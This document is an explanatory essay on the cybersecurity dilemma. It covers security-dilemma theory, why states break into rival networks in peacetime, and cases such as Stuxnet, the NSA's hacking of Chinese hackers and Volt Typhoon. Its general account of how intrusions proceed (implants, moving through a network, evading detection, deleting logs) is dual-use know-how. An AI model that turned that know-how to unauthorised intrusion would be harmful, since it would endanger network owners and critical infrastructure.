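# The cybersecurity dilemma: when defensive hacking is read as preparation for attack

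## The security dilemma and the stages of a network intrusion

The cybersecurity dilemma is a problem in international relations that arises when a state finds another state's hackers in its computer networks. States break into each other's networks in peacetime, often to learn what the other side is planning against them. Spying and sabotage require largely the same access, so a government that discovers a break-in has to guess which one the intruder intends. A fearful government could guess wrong, and an intrusion meant as self-protection could then start a conflict. Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Harvard University, gave the idea its best-known form in a 2017 book. The same problem arises if the intruder is found in a cluster of chips that trains a country's most advanced AI.

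Buchanan's argument combines a theory about fear between states with facts about how hackers work. The theory is older by more than half a century.

### Fear between states that want to be left alone

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) begins with groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Even if none of them means harm, each has to worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on".

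The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view at about the same time. Butterfield (1950) wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that people in wartime see only the enemy's sins, while historians who study the quarrel long afterwards often find that a "terrible predicament" had set two partly justified sides against each other. Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that the two men explained the source of the trouble differently. Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups. Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of imagination, in which people who know that they mean well cannot grasp that others find them frightening.

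In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) made this idea something one could apply case by case. He defined a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Householders do not have this problem, since they can bar their windows without endangering their neighbours. Britain did before the First World War, because it was an island that lived by trade and needed a navy big enough to keep the shipping lanes open. Any navy that big could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies, so it threatened them largely regardless of Britain's intentions.

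Governments find it hard to see that their own defensive measures can look threatening. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a senator that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis uses the exchange to show how this error reinforces itself. A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection to its weapons as proof that the objector has hostile intentions.

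### Jervis's four cases

The dilemma is not equally bad everywhere, and Jervis proposed two variables to explain why.

The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this balance into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar the rival spends on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, which determines how dangerous a crisis is.

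The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. If a state can buy protection that is plainly useless for conquest, its neighbours have less to fear and can learn something about its aims from its purchases. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
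| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | "Doubly dangerous": a severe security dilemma | A security dilemma, but states may still find policies that suit them all |
| Observers can tell the postures apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning by what they build | "Doubly stable" |

The top left case gets its name from two separate problems. A peaceful state cannot show that it is peaceful through its choice of weapons, because it has to buy the same kind as an aggressor. It also cannot rely on its defences, because they do not hold and the best way to protect what it has is to attack. Jervis therefore expects peaceful states in this world to behave like aggressors, with arms races in ordinary times and a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis.

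Jervis concedes that no historical case fits perfectly, but Europe before 1914 comes close. Its leaders thought that the attacker had a great advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. In fact, trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, and Jervis thinks that the same decade would have been "doubly stable" if the decision makers had understood the technology they already owned. Their mistaken beliefs were enough to make Europe dangerous even though its weapons favoured defence, a point that Buchanan later relies on heavily.

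Jervis's nuclear examples show that the severity of the security dilemma can depend heavily on the details of a weapon. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation or the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so a rival that sees one being built learns little about the builder's intentions. Submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were poorly suited to attacking other submarines, so two states that relied on them could each build as many as they liked without endangering the other's missiles. A state could also show that it was peaceful by giving up research on hunting submarines.

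However, a state might still want to do that research to find out what the rival's hunters could do and protect its own boats against them. Studying attack in order to defend is legitimate, but from outside it looks like preparing to attack. This example contains much of the cybersecurity dilemma.

### When reassurance is the wrong answer

When a neighbour is arming, a government has to decide what to do. Booth and Wheeler divide the problem into a "dilemma of interpretation" (are the weapons for protection or for conquest?) and a "dilemma of response" (should the government reassure the neighbour or deter it?). A government that misjudges its neighbour can make enemies of two states that did not want conflict by being too suspicious, or leave itself open to coercion by being too trusting.

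Jervis modeled both situations in a 1976 book, and an essay in *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (Immerman, Labrosse and colleagues, 2022) compares the two models. In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, and each misreads the other's precautions as aggression. The remedy is for each state to signal peaceful intentions more clearly and to recognize its own part in frightening the other. In the deterrence model, one state does want more than safety. Concessions encourage that state to seek more, so the remedy is firmness.

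Each remedy does harm in the other situation, because threats deepen a spiral of mutual fear and goodwill encourages a state bent on conquest. Jervis, who did more than anyone to spread the idea of the security dilemma, warned that too much sensitivity to it can be dangerous. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler wanted limited and legitimate redress, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but with Hitler in power it "helped destroy Europe".

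Jervis came to accept that a state can seek security on one issue and gain on another. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, shared an interest in nuclear arms control while trying to undermine each other elsewhere. Such mixed motives make hacking harder to interpret. A state whose hackers watch for coming attacks and also steal industrial designs is acting partly from fear and partly from greed, and its victim may well find both kinds of intruder in the same month.

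### How an intrusion unfolds

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, whatever the purpose. In general terms it has five stages, though in practice intruders go back and repeat them.

The intruder starts by learning what software the target runs, who works there and which outside firms have access. The aim is usually to find a vulnerability. *Breaking the Cyber-Security Dilemma* (Dunn Cavelty, 2014) gives the standard technical definition, which combines a flaw in the system, an attacker who knows of the flaw and can reach it, and the ability to exploit it. Flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, or "zero-days", attract the most attention, but they are not the usual way in. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), an exchange between Buchanan and several reviewers, notes the finding in Buchanan's book that most successful intrusions use known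 flaws that the owner could in principle have patched.

The intruder next has to get into the network. A stolen password may be enough, or an email that tricks an employee into running a program. Machines with no connection to the internet are much harder to reach, because somebody has to carry the code to them.

Once inside a network, an intruder tries to keep access, usually by installing an implant, which is hidden software, firmware or hardware that survives a restart and provides a lasting way back in. A well-maintained implant can last for years, and Buchanan emphasizes that an intruder can hold this access and decide later what to do with it. Rebecca Slayton, one of the reviewers in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, thinks this makes waiting sound too easy. Access to isolated systems is hard to keep. The longer an intruder waits, the more likely discovery becomes, and the target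 may replace a machine or update a program and unknowingly break the implant. An intruder with a working attack may therefore feel some pressure to use it before it stops working.

The first machine an intruder breaks into is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network. They collect more passwords, map how its machines connect, and work towards the mail server, the design files or the computers that control physical equipment.

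The last stage is the payload, the part of the operation that produces its effect. It might copy files and send them out, wipe every disk it can reach, or feed bad instructions to a machine until the machine breaks.

Spying and attack differ in the payload, but every step before it can serve either purpose. The American military's terms reflect this. According to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Rueter 2011), a master's thesis at Duke University, "computer network attack" covers disrupting or destroying enemy systems, while "computer network exploitation" covers both intelligence collection and "enabling operations". Getting into position for an attack thus seems to fall into the same category as spying.

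The overlap is not complete. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a short article by Buchanan that shares its title with the book, explains that precise damage to a particular system takes more work than theft. The attacker has to study the system closely and sometimes tests the code on a replica, though normally in the attacker's own laboratory, where the target cannot see it. Crude damage takes very little extra work. By Buchanan's account, the attacks that wiped computers at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company needed no more access than an intrusion made for defence would have given. In such cases, the only difference between spying and attacking may be whether the intruder sends a destructive command.

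### Buchanan's argument, premise by premise

Buchanan's definition of the cybersecurity dilemma, which Slayton quotes in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, is roughly that states will sometimes break into the "strategically important networks of other states" to secure their own. In doing so they threaten those states' security, "often unintentionally", which risks escalation and weakens stability.

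Others had used the phrase before. Rueter used it to argue that the security dilemma helps explain why states fail to agree on limits to cyberwarfare. Dunn Cavelty extended it beyond relations between states, arguing that what governments do in cyberspace for national security makes ordinary citizens less secure.

Slayton objects that Buchanan's wording is too narrow because states rarely hack for cybersecurity alone. The United States and Israel broke into the networks of Iran's enrichment plants because of a possible Iranian bomb, and Chinese industrial espionage is for economic and sometimes military gain. She is right about the motives, and the definition would lose little if "security" replaced "cybersecurity" in its opening words. The espionage example is a bigger problem for the definition, since a state hacking for profit is not trying to protect itself.

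The case also differs from the ones Jervis had in mind. Britain built its fleet in its own yards, but Buchanan stresses that a state that wants a cyber weapon usually has to do part of the building inside the other country's networks, so the preparation is itself a trespass. Rivals in the past could count each other's troops by satellite, even if they doubted each other's intentions. Kello (2017) observes in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, that rivals in cyberspace are often unsure of each other's capabilities as well.

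Buchanan bases the argument on three "pillars": offence needs early intrusion, defence benefits from intrusion, and every intrusion into an important network is threatening. The third combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and Buchanan's treatment of Jervis's two variables adds another claim. The argument has five premises when each claim is stated separately so that it can be tested.

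1. A state that wants the option of a serious, targeted cyberattack must get into the target's network well before it would use that option. This is so even if it wants the option only as a deterrent or for a contingency plan.
2. A state that wants only to defend itself also gains from intruding, because inside a rival's network it can learn which tools the rival's hackers use and whom they mean to hit next.
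3. A state that discovers an intrusion cannot reliably tell whether the intruder came to spy, to defend itself or to prepare an attack.
4. The intruder may mean no harm, while policymakers believe that in cyberspace the attacker has the upper hand.
5. The state that discovers the intrusion is afraid of what may follow, and its fear leads it to escalate, perhaps by striking first.

If all five hold, two states that want nothing except safety can hack their way into a conflict that neither of them chose.

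Some premises matter more to the argument than others. Buchanan grants that one could stop after the point about early access, because even a contingency plan can be misread. If defensive intrusions turned out to be rare or useless, the argument would lose its most striking part but still hold. It would fail if targets could reliably tell spies from saboteurs, because they would then know which they had found.

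The fourth premise combines a claim about intruders' motives with a claim about policymakers' beliefs, and the two would fail for different reasons. If most intruders do mean harm, the target faces Jervis's deterrence problem, and reassurance is the wrong response. In the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Buchanan replies to Slayton that the attacker's advantage need not be real as long as policymakers think it is. Jervis explained the outbreak of war in 1914 the same way.

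Even a government that is thoroughly alarmed by what it finds in its networks can decide to clean them up and say nothing rather than escalate. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in the same exchange, admires Buchanan's account of how intrusions work but finds the claim that they tend to escalate "less convincing".

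## Why states break into rival networks in peacetime

The first two premises of Buchanan's argument explain why states break into rival networks in peacetime. An attacker has to get in early, because a targeted cyberattack takes too long to prepare once a crisis has begun. A defender breaks in because a rival's computers hold information about coming attacks that is hard to get anywhere else. The evidence for both premises is fairly good, though most of it concerns the United States and much of it comes from leaks and anonymous officials.

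### Why an attacker cannot wait for the crisis

Unlike a missile crew, which can do almost all of its preparation at home, a hacker has to do much of it in the other side's systems, as Buchanan points out in *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, a 2017 Defense One interview.

The work is slow, partly because somebody has to find a flaw in the software the target runs and write a program to exploit it. The machines that matter most may have no connection to the internet. A government has to approve the operation, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to move carefully. Success at one stage does little to speed up the next. Peters (2021), a former US Air Force intelligence officer who reviewed Buchanan's book, lists this lack of momentum among its main points about offence. A hacker who has broken into one machine has to work out where it sits in the network and then look for the next one,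 whereas an army that breaks through a front line can pour through the gap.

The best-known example is Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly wrote to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate one kind of uranium from another. Stuxnet broke them by changing their speed while the operators' screens went on showing normal readings. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nitro Zeus* puts the number destroyed at 1,000.

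The developers of such a program had to know which controllers the plant used, how its engineers had connected them to the centrifuges, what speeds would wreck a rotor and what a normal reading looked like. Buchanan told Defense One that "months if not years" of reconnaissance in Iranian networks came first. The two governments had therefore been intruding long before they had a weapon they could use.

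Stuxnet was unusually demanding, and many attacks need much less. Nina Kollars, another reviewer in the exchange by Nye and colleagues, cites the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that routes internet traffic. Somebody took control of tens of thousands of household devices, such as cameras and DVD players, and used them to flood Dyn with requests. Kollars writes that this disrupted thousands of companies in Europe and the United States for days, and that a security journalist traced the code to a fight over customers who play the video game Minecraft. An attacker does not need to enter the victim's network to flood it with requests.

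A state that only wants to cause trouble could do so at short notice, for example by flooding websites with traffic, but it would have little control over what broke or for how long. Such an attack is no use to an air force that needs one radar to shut down at four in the morning. The premise that attackers must break in beforehand is therefore true only of targeted attacks, which is enough for Buchanan's argument because military planners mostly want targeted attacks.

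*U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan If Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict*, a New York Times report by Sanger and Mazzetti from February 2016, describes Nitro Zeus, a plan the United States developed in the early years of the Obama administration. If diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme failed and war followed, American hackers were to disable Iran's air defences, its communications and crucial parts of its power grid. At its height the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel and cost tens of millions of dollars. The Americans also placed implants in Iranian networks to "prepare the battlefield". Intelligence agencies worked separately on a worm for the nuclear site at Fordow, as a follow-up to Stuxnet.

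The administration shelved Nitro Zeus after it reached a nuclear agreement with Iran, but the United States had already broken into Iranian networks to prepare for the attack. Lin (2016), in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, quotes the report's explanation that the plan would give President Obama an option less drastic than all-out war if Iran attacked America or one of its allies. Many people would call that prudent, but it required American code inside Iranian networks while diplomacy still had a chance of succeeding. Buchanan asks whether the Iranians, if they had found that code, would have known it was for a contingency or would have expected an attack. Washington now accuses Beijing of similar preparations inside American infrastructure, in the campaign known as Volt Typhoon.

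Early intrusion makes sense whenever an attack would take longer to prepare than the warning time a government expects to have. Many crises last days or weeks, but Stuxnet took months or years to prepare.

AI may narrow that gap. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency are getting access to more commercial models that find vulnerabilities and automate parts of cyber operations. If a model can find a usable flaw in an afternoon, that part of the work can wait until a crisis starts. A model might also map a network much faster than a human team could, but it would still have to be inside the network, and somebody would still have to carry the code to a machine with no outside connection. AI therefore weakens the case for early access mainly where the target is online and the attacker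 does not need to know much about the equipment behind it.

### Whether access keeps

Slayton's objection that access decays raises a doubt about the whole practice, because whatever a state plants in peacetime may be gone by the time war starts.

Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a one in ten chance each month of losing an implant. The chance that it still works after a year is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28 percent, which is too low for a war plan to rely on. With three independent implants in the same network, the chance that at least one survives the year rises to about 63 percent, and replacing each implant as it fails raises the odds further. In practice the losses are not independent, because a defender who finds one implant will search for others like it, so a careful intruder would want several different tools and several ways in.

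Decay therefore makes each intrusion less valuable but means that states need more of them. A government with few skilled hackers might decide, given the upkeep, that it can do without the option, but one that has decided it needs the option has to keep breaking in. On balance, Slayton's objection strengthens the first premise, at least for the large powers.

Even the United States appears to struggle with this upkeep. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that "the demand far exceeds the supply" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Military commanders were asking for more cyber operations than the force could carry out. The long preparation and constant maintenance each option needs could explain the shortfall, but so could a shortage of trained people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China,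 Iran and the Threats* suggests that staffing is at least part of the cause, since Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, has struggled to supply enough people for its existing missions.

Decay also gives an intruder some reason to strike early, but Lindsay points to a good reason to keep listening without attacking. The access that would allow an attack also supplies intelligence every day, and a failed attack shows the target which tools the intruder has and ends the collection that depended on them.

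In peacetime Lindsay is probably right, because years of future intelligence are worth more than one act of sabotage. As war starts to look likely, future intelligence becomes less valuable and striking first becomes more so. An intruder who then learns that the target is about to replace its control system has a reason to strike before the replacement.

### Implants that serve as warnings

Implants for spying and sabotage both depend on secrecy, but governments sometimes also place code that they want the other side to know about.

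The Washington Post reported in 2017 on one such operation, part of the Obama administration's response to Russian interference in the 2016 election. Anonymous officials said the United States was putting code into sensitive Russian systems in an operation "designed to be detected by Moscow" but not to do significant damage. Alyza Sebenius, who interviewed Buchanan for Defense One, observed that Americans could see this as defensive because it would discourage further interference. But Russians could reasonably see it as code that an American leader might one day use for any purpose.

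Two years later Sanger and Perlroth (2019) reported in the New York Times that the United States was stepping up its intrusions into Russia's electric power grid as a warning to President Putin. Current and former officials told them that American code inside the grid and other targets was the classified companion to operations the government had discussed more openly, against Russian disinformation and hacking units around the 2018 midterm elections. American hackers had been probing the grid since at least 2012, according to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, and there was no evidence that they had turned off anyone's power. The newer intrusions placed potentially crippling malware deeper in the system than the United States had tried before.

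WTOP's *US ramping up cyber attacks on Russia* (2019), a summary of the Times report, describes this code as partly a warning and partly a means to attack if a significant conflict with Russia broke out. These purposes conflict because Russian engineers can remove any code they find, so an intruder who gives a clear warning loses some of the access that made the warning worth heeding.

A state can get around this by telling the target that the code exists but not where it is. A newspaper article does that very well. In *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking*, Bershidsky (2019) considered the grid's weakness unremarkable and asked why American officials had apparently helped to publicize the operation. They may have done so to send Russia this message.

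Bershidsky's own answer was that the officials were telling Moscow that Russia could come under attack without the White House's authorization. Some of the reporting fits this: two administration officials believed that President Trump had not received a detailed briefing on the implants, and Pentagon and intelligence officials spoke of "broad hesitation" about telling him more. In that case, a Russian analyst who took the code for a considered decision by Trump would have been wrong about who made it. The Kremlin's public reaction was mild. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Says Report on Alleged U.S. Power Grid Incursion Is Worrying* (2019) reports that the Russian government took the story to show that a cyber war was possible in theory.

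Warnings like this fit awkwardly into Buchanan's argument, because in a security dilemma a state frightens its neighbour without meaning to. Here the United States wanted Russia to be afraid, which makes the case closer to ordinary deterrence. But once officials have told a newspaper that they keep code in a rival's power grid for use in a war, the rival has less reason to believe that the next American implant it finds is only there to monitor hackers.

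### How the NSA hacked the hackers

Governments say little about the intrusions they make for defence, so good examples are rare. Buchanan's main one comes from an NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency.

In the mid-2000s the NSA began to use the code name BYZANTINE HADES for Chinese intrusions into American networks. One group of these hackers, BYZANTINE CANDOR, targeted American defence contractors, among others. The NSA's own network defenders, in its Threat Operations Center, asked another part of the agency, Tailored Access Operations, for "actionable intelligence" on the group. Tailored Access Operations breaks into foreign networks.

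The American hackers started with the intermediate machines that Chinese hackers used to reach their targets. From there they could watch the Chinese hackers at work. They then traced the operations back to their source and broke into five of the computers used to launch them.

According to Buchanan, those computers held material on "future targets", including biographies of senior White House officials and of people who worked for the government or its contractors. The NSA also got the source code of the hackers' programs, their new tools, and details of the flaws they were exploiting. Defenders can use such information to decide what to do next.

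| What the intruder learns | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|
| Which servers the rival's hackers use to control their operations | Block traffic to and from those servers |
| The code of the rival's malicious programs | Write detection rules for that code, and search their own networks for copies already there |
| Whom the rival means to hit, and by what route | Strengthen those defences before the attempt |
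| A software flaw that the rival is about to exploit | Warn the software's maker, or otherwise protect their own systems |

Much of the response is automatic. The NSA feeds what it learns into a system on the networks it protects. The system can block incoming traffic, slow it down, send back misleading replies or let the hackers believe that their operation has worked. By 2011 the agency was using it against 28 major categories of threat. In one case the NSA's defenders anticipated and stopped a BYZANTINE HADES attempt to target four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Chief of Naval Operations.

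That success is good evidence that advance intelligence helps. It is weaker evidence that intrusion helps, because the NSA has other ways to watch foreign hackers and the warning may have come from one of them.

Other parts of the system look less defensive. The NSA has placed code on servers and computers around the world. When intelligence about a threat alerts this code, the agency can interfere with the traffic by cutting a connection, redirecting it or sending malicious code to the target. The programme that NSA documents call "dynamic defense" thus depends on implants in many places and can deliver an attack.

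Buchanan compares defensive intrusion with stationing a few soldiers inside a rival's territory. The soldiers would help a country defend itself because they would see an invasion being prepared, but sending them there would itself be an invasion. States are tempted to break into rival networks because an intrusion gives some of the same early warning and passes for spying, which every government does and expects others to do.

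Peters complains that Buchanan never developed BYZANTINE CANDOR into a full case study told from several points of view. The complaint is fair, and the Chinese point of view would help most, since Buchanan can only speculate about how China would have interpreted the NSA's presence if it had found it. The second premise claims only that a state can break into a network for sincerely defensive reasons and get useful results. The case shows this, but it is not evidence that the target would have panicked.

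### Defend forward

In 2018 the Pentagon made defensive intrusion a declared policy under the name "defend forward". Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018) reported that the Pentagon promised to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when that activity fell short of armed conflict. In practice, American operators work abroad, close to where an attack begins. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* treats the controversy over the phrase as overblown because the American military already operated abroad in every other domain.

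Defend forward goes further than the NSA's operation against BYZANTINE CANDOR. In that operation, the NSA collected information from the five Chinese computers and passed it to American defenders. Under defend forward, the Americans may also interfere with the hackers' work. The targets see that interference as an attack, even if its purpose is to prevent one.

In the same strategy, the Pentagon committed to spying on its rivals in cyberspace and building offensive capabilities for a crisis or conflict. The policy is therefore little help in interpreting an American intrusion. A Chinese official who found American hackers in a government network and consulted the strategy would learn that they might be there to spy, disrupt Chinese hackers or prepare for war.

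American teams also search for rival hackers where they have permission. In a "hunt forward" mission, a friendly government invites a team from Cyber Command to look for intruders on its networks. The force that runs these missions deployed 22 times in 2023 to help foreign governments, according to *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments* (Demarest, 2024). Lithuania and Albania have hosted such teams.

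The owner of the network agrees to a hunt forward mission, so it is not an intrusion. Russia may be annoyed when Americans find its malware in Lithuania and teach everyone to recognize it, but the mission does not put Americans in Russia's own computers. But the team sees only what the rival has already used against the host. It cannot read a list of people the rival plans to target, as the NSA could on the Chinese machines.

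American policy has kept to the 2018 approach under three administrations. Erica Lonergan, who helped draft the Pentagon's 2023 strategy, points out that both defend forward and "persistent engagement" survived under President Biden (Lonergan, in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*). *Welcome to Cyber Realism* (Brooking and Lonergan, 2023) concedes that the 2023 document offered nothing as momentous as its predecessors. In its March 2026 strategy, the White House promised to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks" and warned adversaries that they were "on notice" (White House, 2026). According to Just Security, the strategy echoes officials who have embraced offensive hacking as a routine instrument of statecraft.

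The bigger change is that the Pentagon now wants hacking to be part of ordinary warfare. Sutton said in September 2026 that cyber operations were shifting from a way to counter other hackers to "an integrated tool of cyber warfare". A new Pentagon strategy, due that month, was to build on this shift. According to Defense One, planners would use the same process to plan airstrikes and the disruption of an enemy's communications or computers, and officials cited recent operations in Iran and Venezuela as examples.

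President Trump and others attributed the power cuts in Venezuela during the capture of Nicolás Maduro to a cyberattack, but experts told Otto's publication that the visible physical attacks alone could explain them. Even so, if every commander with a war plan wants hacking to be part of it, the United States needs early access to many more networks than it did when its hackers mostly fought other hackers.

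In the 2017 interview, Buchanan suggested that in perhaps thirty years hacking would be so bound up with the rest of statecraft that people would drop the prefix "cyber" and talk about the security dilemma again. Nine years later, the Pentagon has moved much of the way toward treating hacking as part of statecraft.

A US presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 also directs the creation of a private-sector hacking programme. Under the memorandum, vetted firms may act against foreign criminal groups but not against state-directed hackers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*). Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, thinks the programme raises novel questions for participating firms.

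The rule is sensible in principle, but it relies on firms being able to tell criminal hackers from state hackers. Joseph Nye, who introduced the exchange on Buchanan's book, mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the People's Liberation Army from nine to five and for themselves from five to nine. A company that pursued one of these men as a criminal could break into a military computer, and the Chinese army would have no obvious reason to believe that the company was investigating fraud.

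### What could replace defensive intrusion

The second premise is that intrusion helps a defender. This premise would matter much less if the defender could get the same help without breaking in.

One alternative is passive collection, in which an agency reads traffic as it passes through the internet's main routers and switches. The United States does this on an enormous scale, with the help of telecommunications companies. Canada's signals intelligence agency uses a system of more than 200 sensors around the world to follow known threats and discover new ones. Buchanan accepts that such collection yields useful defensive intelligence even without intrusions.

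He brings it up to answer a different objection, that only the most sophisticated states could hack other states' hackers, so the argument applies to very few states. He replies that the United States and its partners probably need intrusions less than other countries do. A state that cannot tap the core of the internet has fewer ways to see an attack coming, and one of them is to break into its rival's computers.

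The reply is clever, but it only addresses whether states need to break into rival networks, and a state may need to do this without being able to. The evidence on ability supports Buchanan more than the objection allows. When Nye and colleagues wrote in 2018, the Council on Foreign Relations' database of cyber operations already contained almost 200 state-sponsored attacks by 16 countries, so the United States was plainly not the only country able to break into foreign networks. The database does not establish how many of those 16 countries broke in for defensive reasons, and there is much less evidence on that question.

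The American case is in some ways better support for the premise than Buchanan's argument about poorer states. The NSA had the best passive collection in the world and still broke into the five computers. Reading traffic in transit can reveal a lot about an operation that is under way, though less if the traffic is encrypted. It cannot reveal source code that has never left the programmer's machine, or a file on officials whom nobody has yet tried to hack. Passive collection can reduce the number of defensive intrusions, but it does not supply the information a state would most want from one.

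The other alternative is for states to defend their own networks better. Buchanan told Defense One that if firewalls stopped every intrusion, the United States would not need to break into Chinese networks to improve its defences, and it would be easy to tell offence from defence, but he said this was a long way off. Even so, most successful intrusions use flaws that the owner could have patched, so ordinary maintenance would stop many of them without anyone entering a foreign computer. Slayton adds that well-run organizations can reduce the cost of defence, and Buchanan recommends that states invest in basic defences.

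The defensive value of breaking into rival networks depends on what a state has to protect. A small country with a few important networks might do better to learn them thoroughly and assign its best people to guard them. A large country has far more machines than it can maintain, and an attacker needs only one neglected machine. Intrusion then looks more worthwhile, because seeing a rival's new tool once can help protect every network on which the defender installs the right detection rule.

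The United States breaks into foreign networks partly because this is politically easier than securing its own. About 90 percent of the American power grid is privately owned, and Buchanan thinks the companies want neither regulation nor a government presence in their networks. An administration can break into five computers in China with only its own hackers and its own approval, but it would have to fight the grid's owners over the rules and the cost to make them replace their old equipment. The United States would probably hack fewer foreign computers in self-defence if it could regulate its own utilities more easily.

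## Can the target tell spying from attack preparation?

Buchanan's third premise, on which the rest of the argument depends, is that when a state finds an intruder in its network, it cannot reliably tell what the intruder came for. Investigators have recently done somewhat better than the premise suggests. They can often learn something about an intruder's purpose, but this takes a long time, and they do worst in networks that are valuable targets for both spying and attack.

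The victim needs to know what the intruders' access would let them do, who they are, and what they intend. Public debate often treats an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them. Technicians can usually work out what the access allows, because the evidence is in their own network. Identifying the intruders takes more detective work, and governments often keep the proof secret. Intent is hardest to establish because it exists only in the minds of people in another country, who may not have decided yet and can change their plans without touching the network.

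In the exchange by Nye and colleagues, Lindsay calls the problem "collection-disruption indistinguishability". It differs from the problem Jervis described because the victim of a hack has to work out whether an intruder is collecting information or preparing to break something, rather than whether a weapon is for attack or defence. Lindsay points out that the problem is older than computers, since a human agent can spy one day and commit sabotage the next, but thinks hacking makes it especially acute.

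### What investigators can observe

Investigators rarely find a statement of purpose, so they have to infer one from what the intruder did.

| What investigators find | What it suggests | Why it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The network the intruder chose | Foreign ministry email suggests spying; a water utility holds few secrets, so entry there suggests sabotage | Some networks, such as telephone systems, are worth both spying on and disabling, and a small firm may only be a route into a larger one |
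| The files the intruder copied | Emails and call records suggest spying; wiring diagrams suggest sabotage | Spies also collect technical plans, and an intruder who came to steal can return to do damage |
| The tools the intruder left | A program that wipes disks or commands machinery is strong evidence of attack preparation | If there is no such program, the intruder may simply not have sent it yet |
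| Whether the intruder reached machine controls | Physical damage is possible | The intruder may have been exploring |
| What the intruder did after getting in | Years of upkeep with little theft suggest that the access itself is the goal | A patient spy may also wait, and an intruder who deletes logs can hide a theft |

Some of these clues are much more informative than others. Almost every intruder steals passwords, so a stolen password doesn't help the target judge the intruder's purpose. Few spies need the settings of a relay that protects a power line, so the theft of those settings is stronger evidence of attack preparation.

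Investigators often can't learn much about an intruder's intent from the tools. Many skilled intruders now "live off the land", using the administrative programs already on the victim's machines and bringing little software of their own. Investigators then find an ordinary account doing fairly ordinary things. Finding software that only copies files is weak evidence that the intruder only wants to spy, since the intruder could later use the same access to install something destructive.

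### Volt Typhoon

The most important test of the premise is a Chinese campaign in American infrastructure. Microsoft (2023) disclosed it that May and named the group Volt Typhoon. The hackers had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted organizations in Guam, an American island with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Microsoft thought they meant to spy and stay hidden for as long as possible. It had only "moderate confidence" that they were also developing ways to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

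American agencies were much firmer in early 2024. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA, the FBI and others, the American agencies expressed "high confidence" that the hackers were prepositioning, which means gaining and keeping access in peacetime so that an attack could follow later. They considered the campaign inconsistent with traditional espionage.

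They gave several reasons. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were small organizations. After stealing passwords, the hackers did very little except explore the network and come back to check that their access still worked. They probably copied one victim's main password database from three servers over four years. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

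They took mostly technical material, including diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear (the equipment that routes and interrupts electric current) from one organization's file server. They also tried manufacturers' default passwords for industrial equipment. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

The clearest example is a water company, whose network the hackers entered through its remote-access system with an administrator's password. Over nine months they moved to a file server, then to the server that held the passwords, and then to a server next to the industrial equipment. There they looked through an administrator's saved connections, which potentially gave them access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

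This is good evidence, though parts of it are weaker than they look. At a 2024 U.S. House hearing, the chair said the hackers were not trying to steal data and added, "It is worse." If spies nearly always steal something, it is reasonable to infer attack preparation from a lack of theft. But CISA found that these hackers selectively deleted logs, so investigators may have missed some thefts. CISA also noted that some of the small victims provide services to larger organizations, which a spy might want to reach through them.

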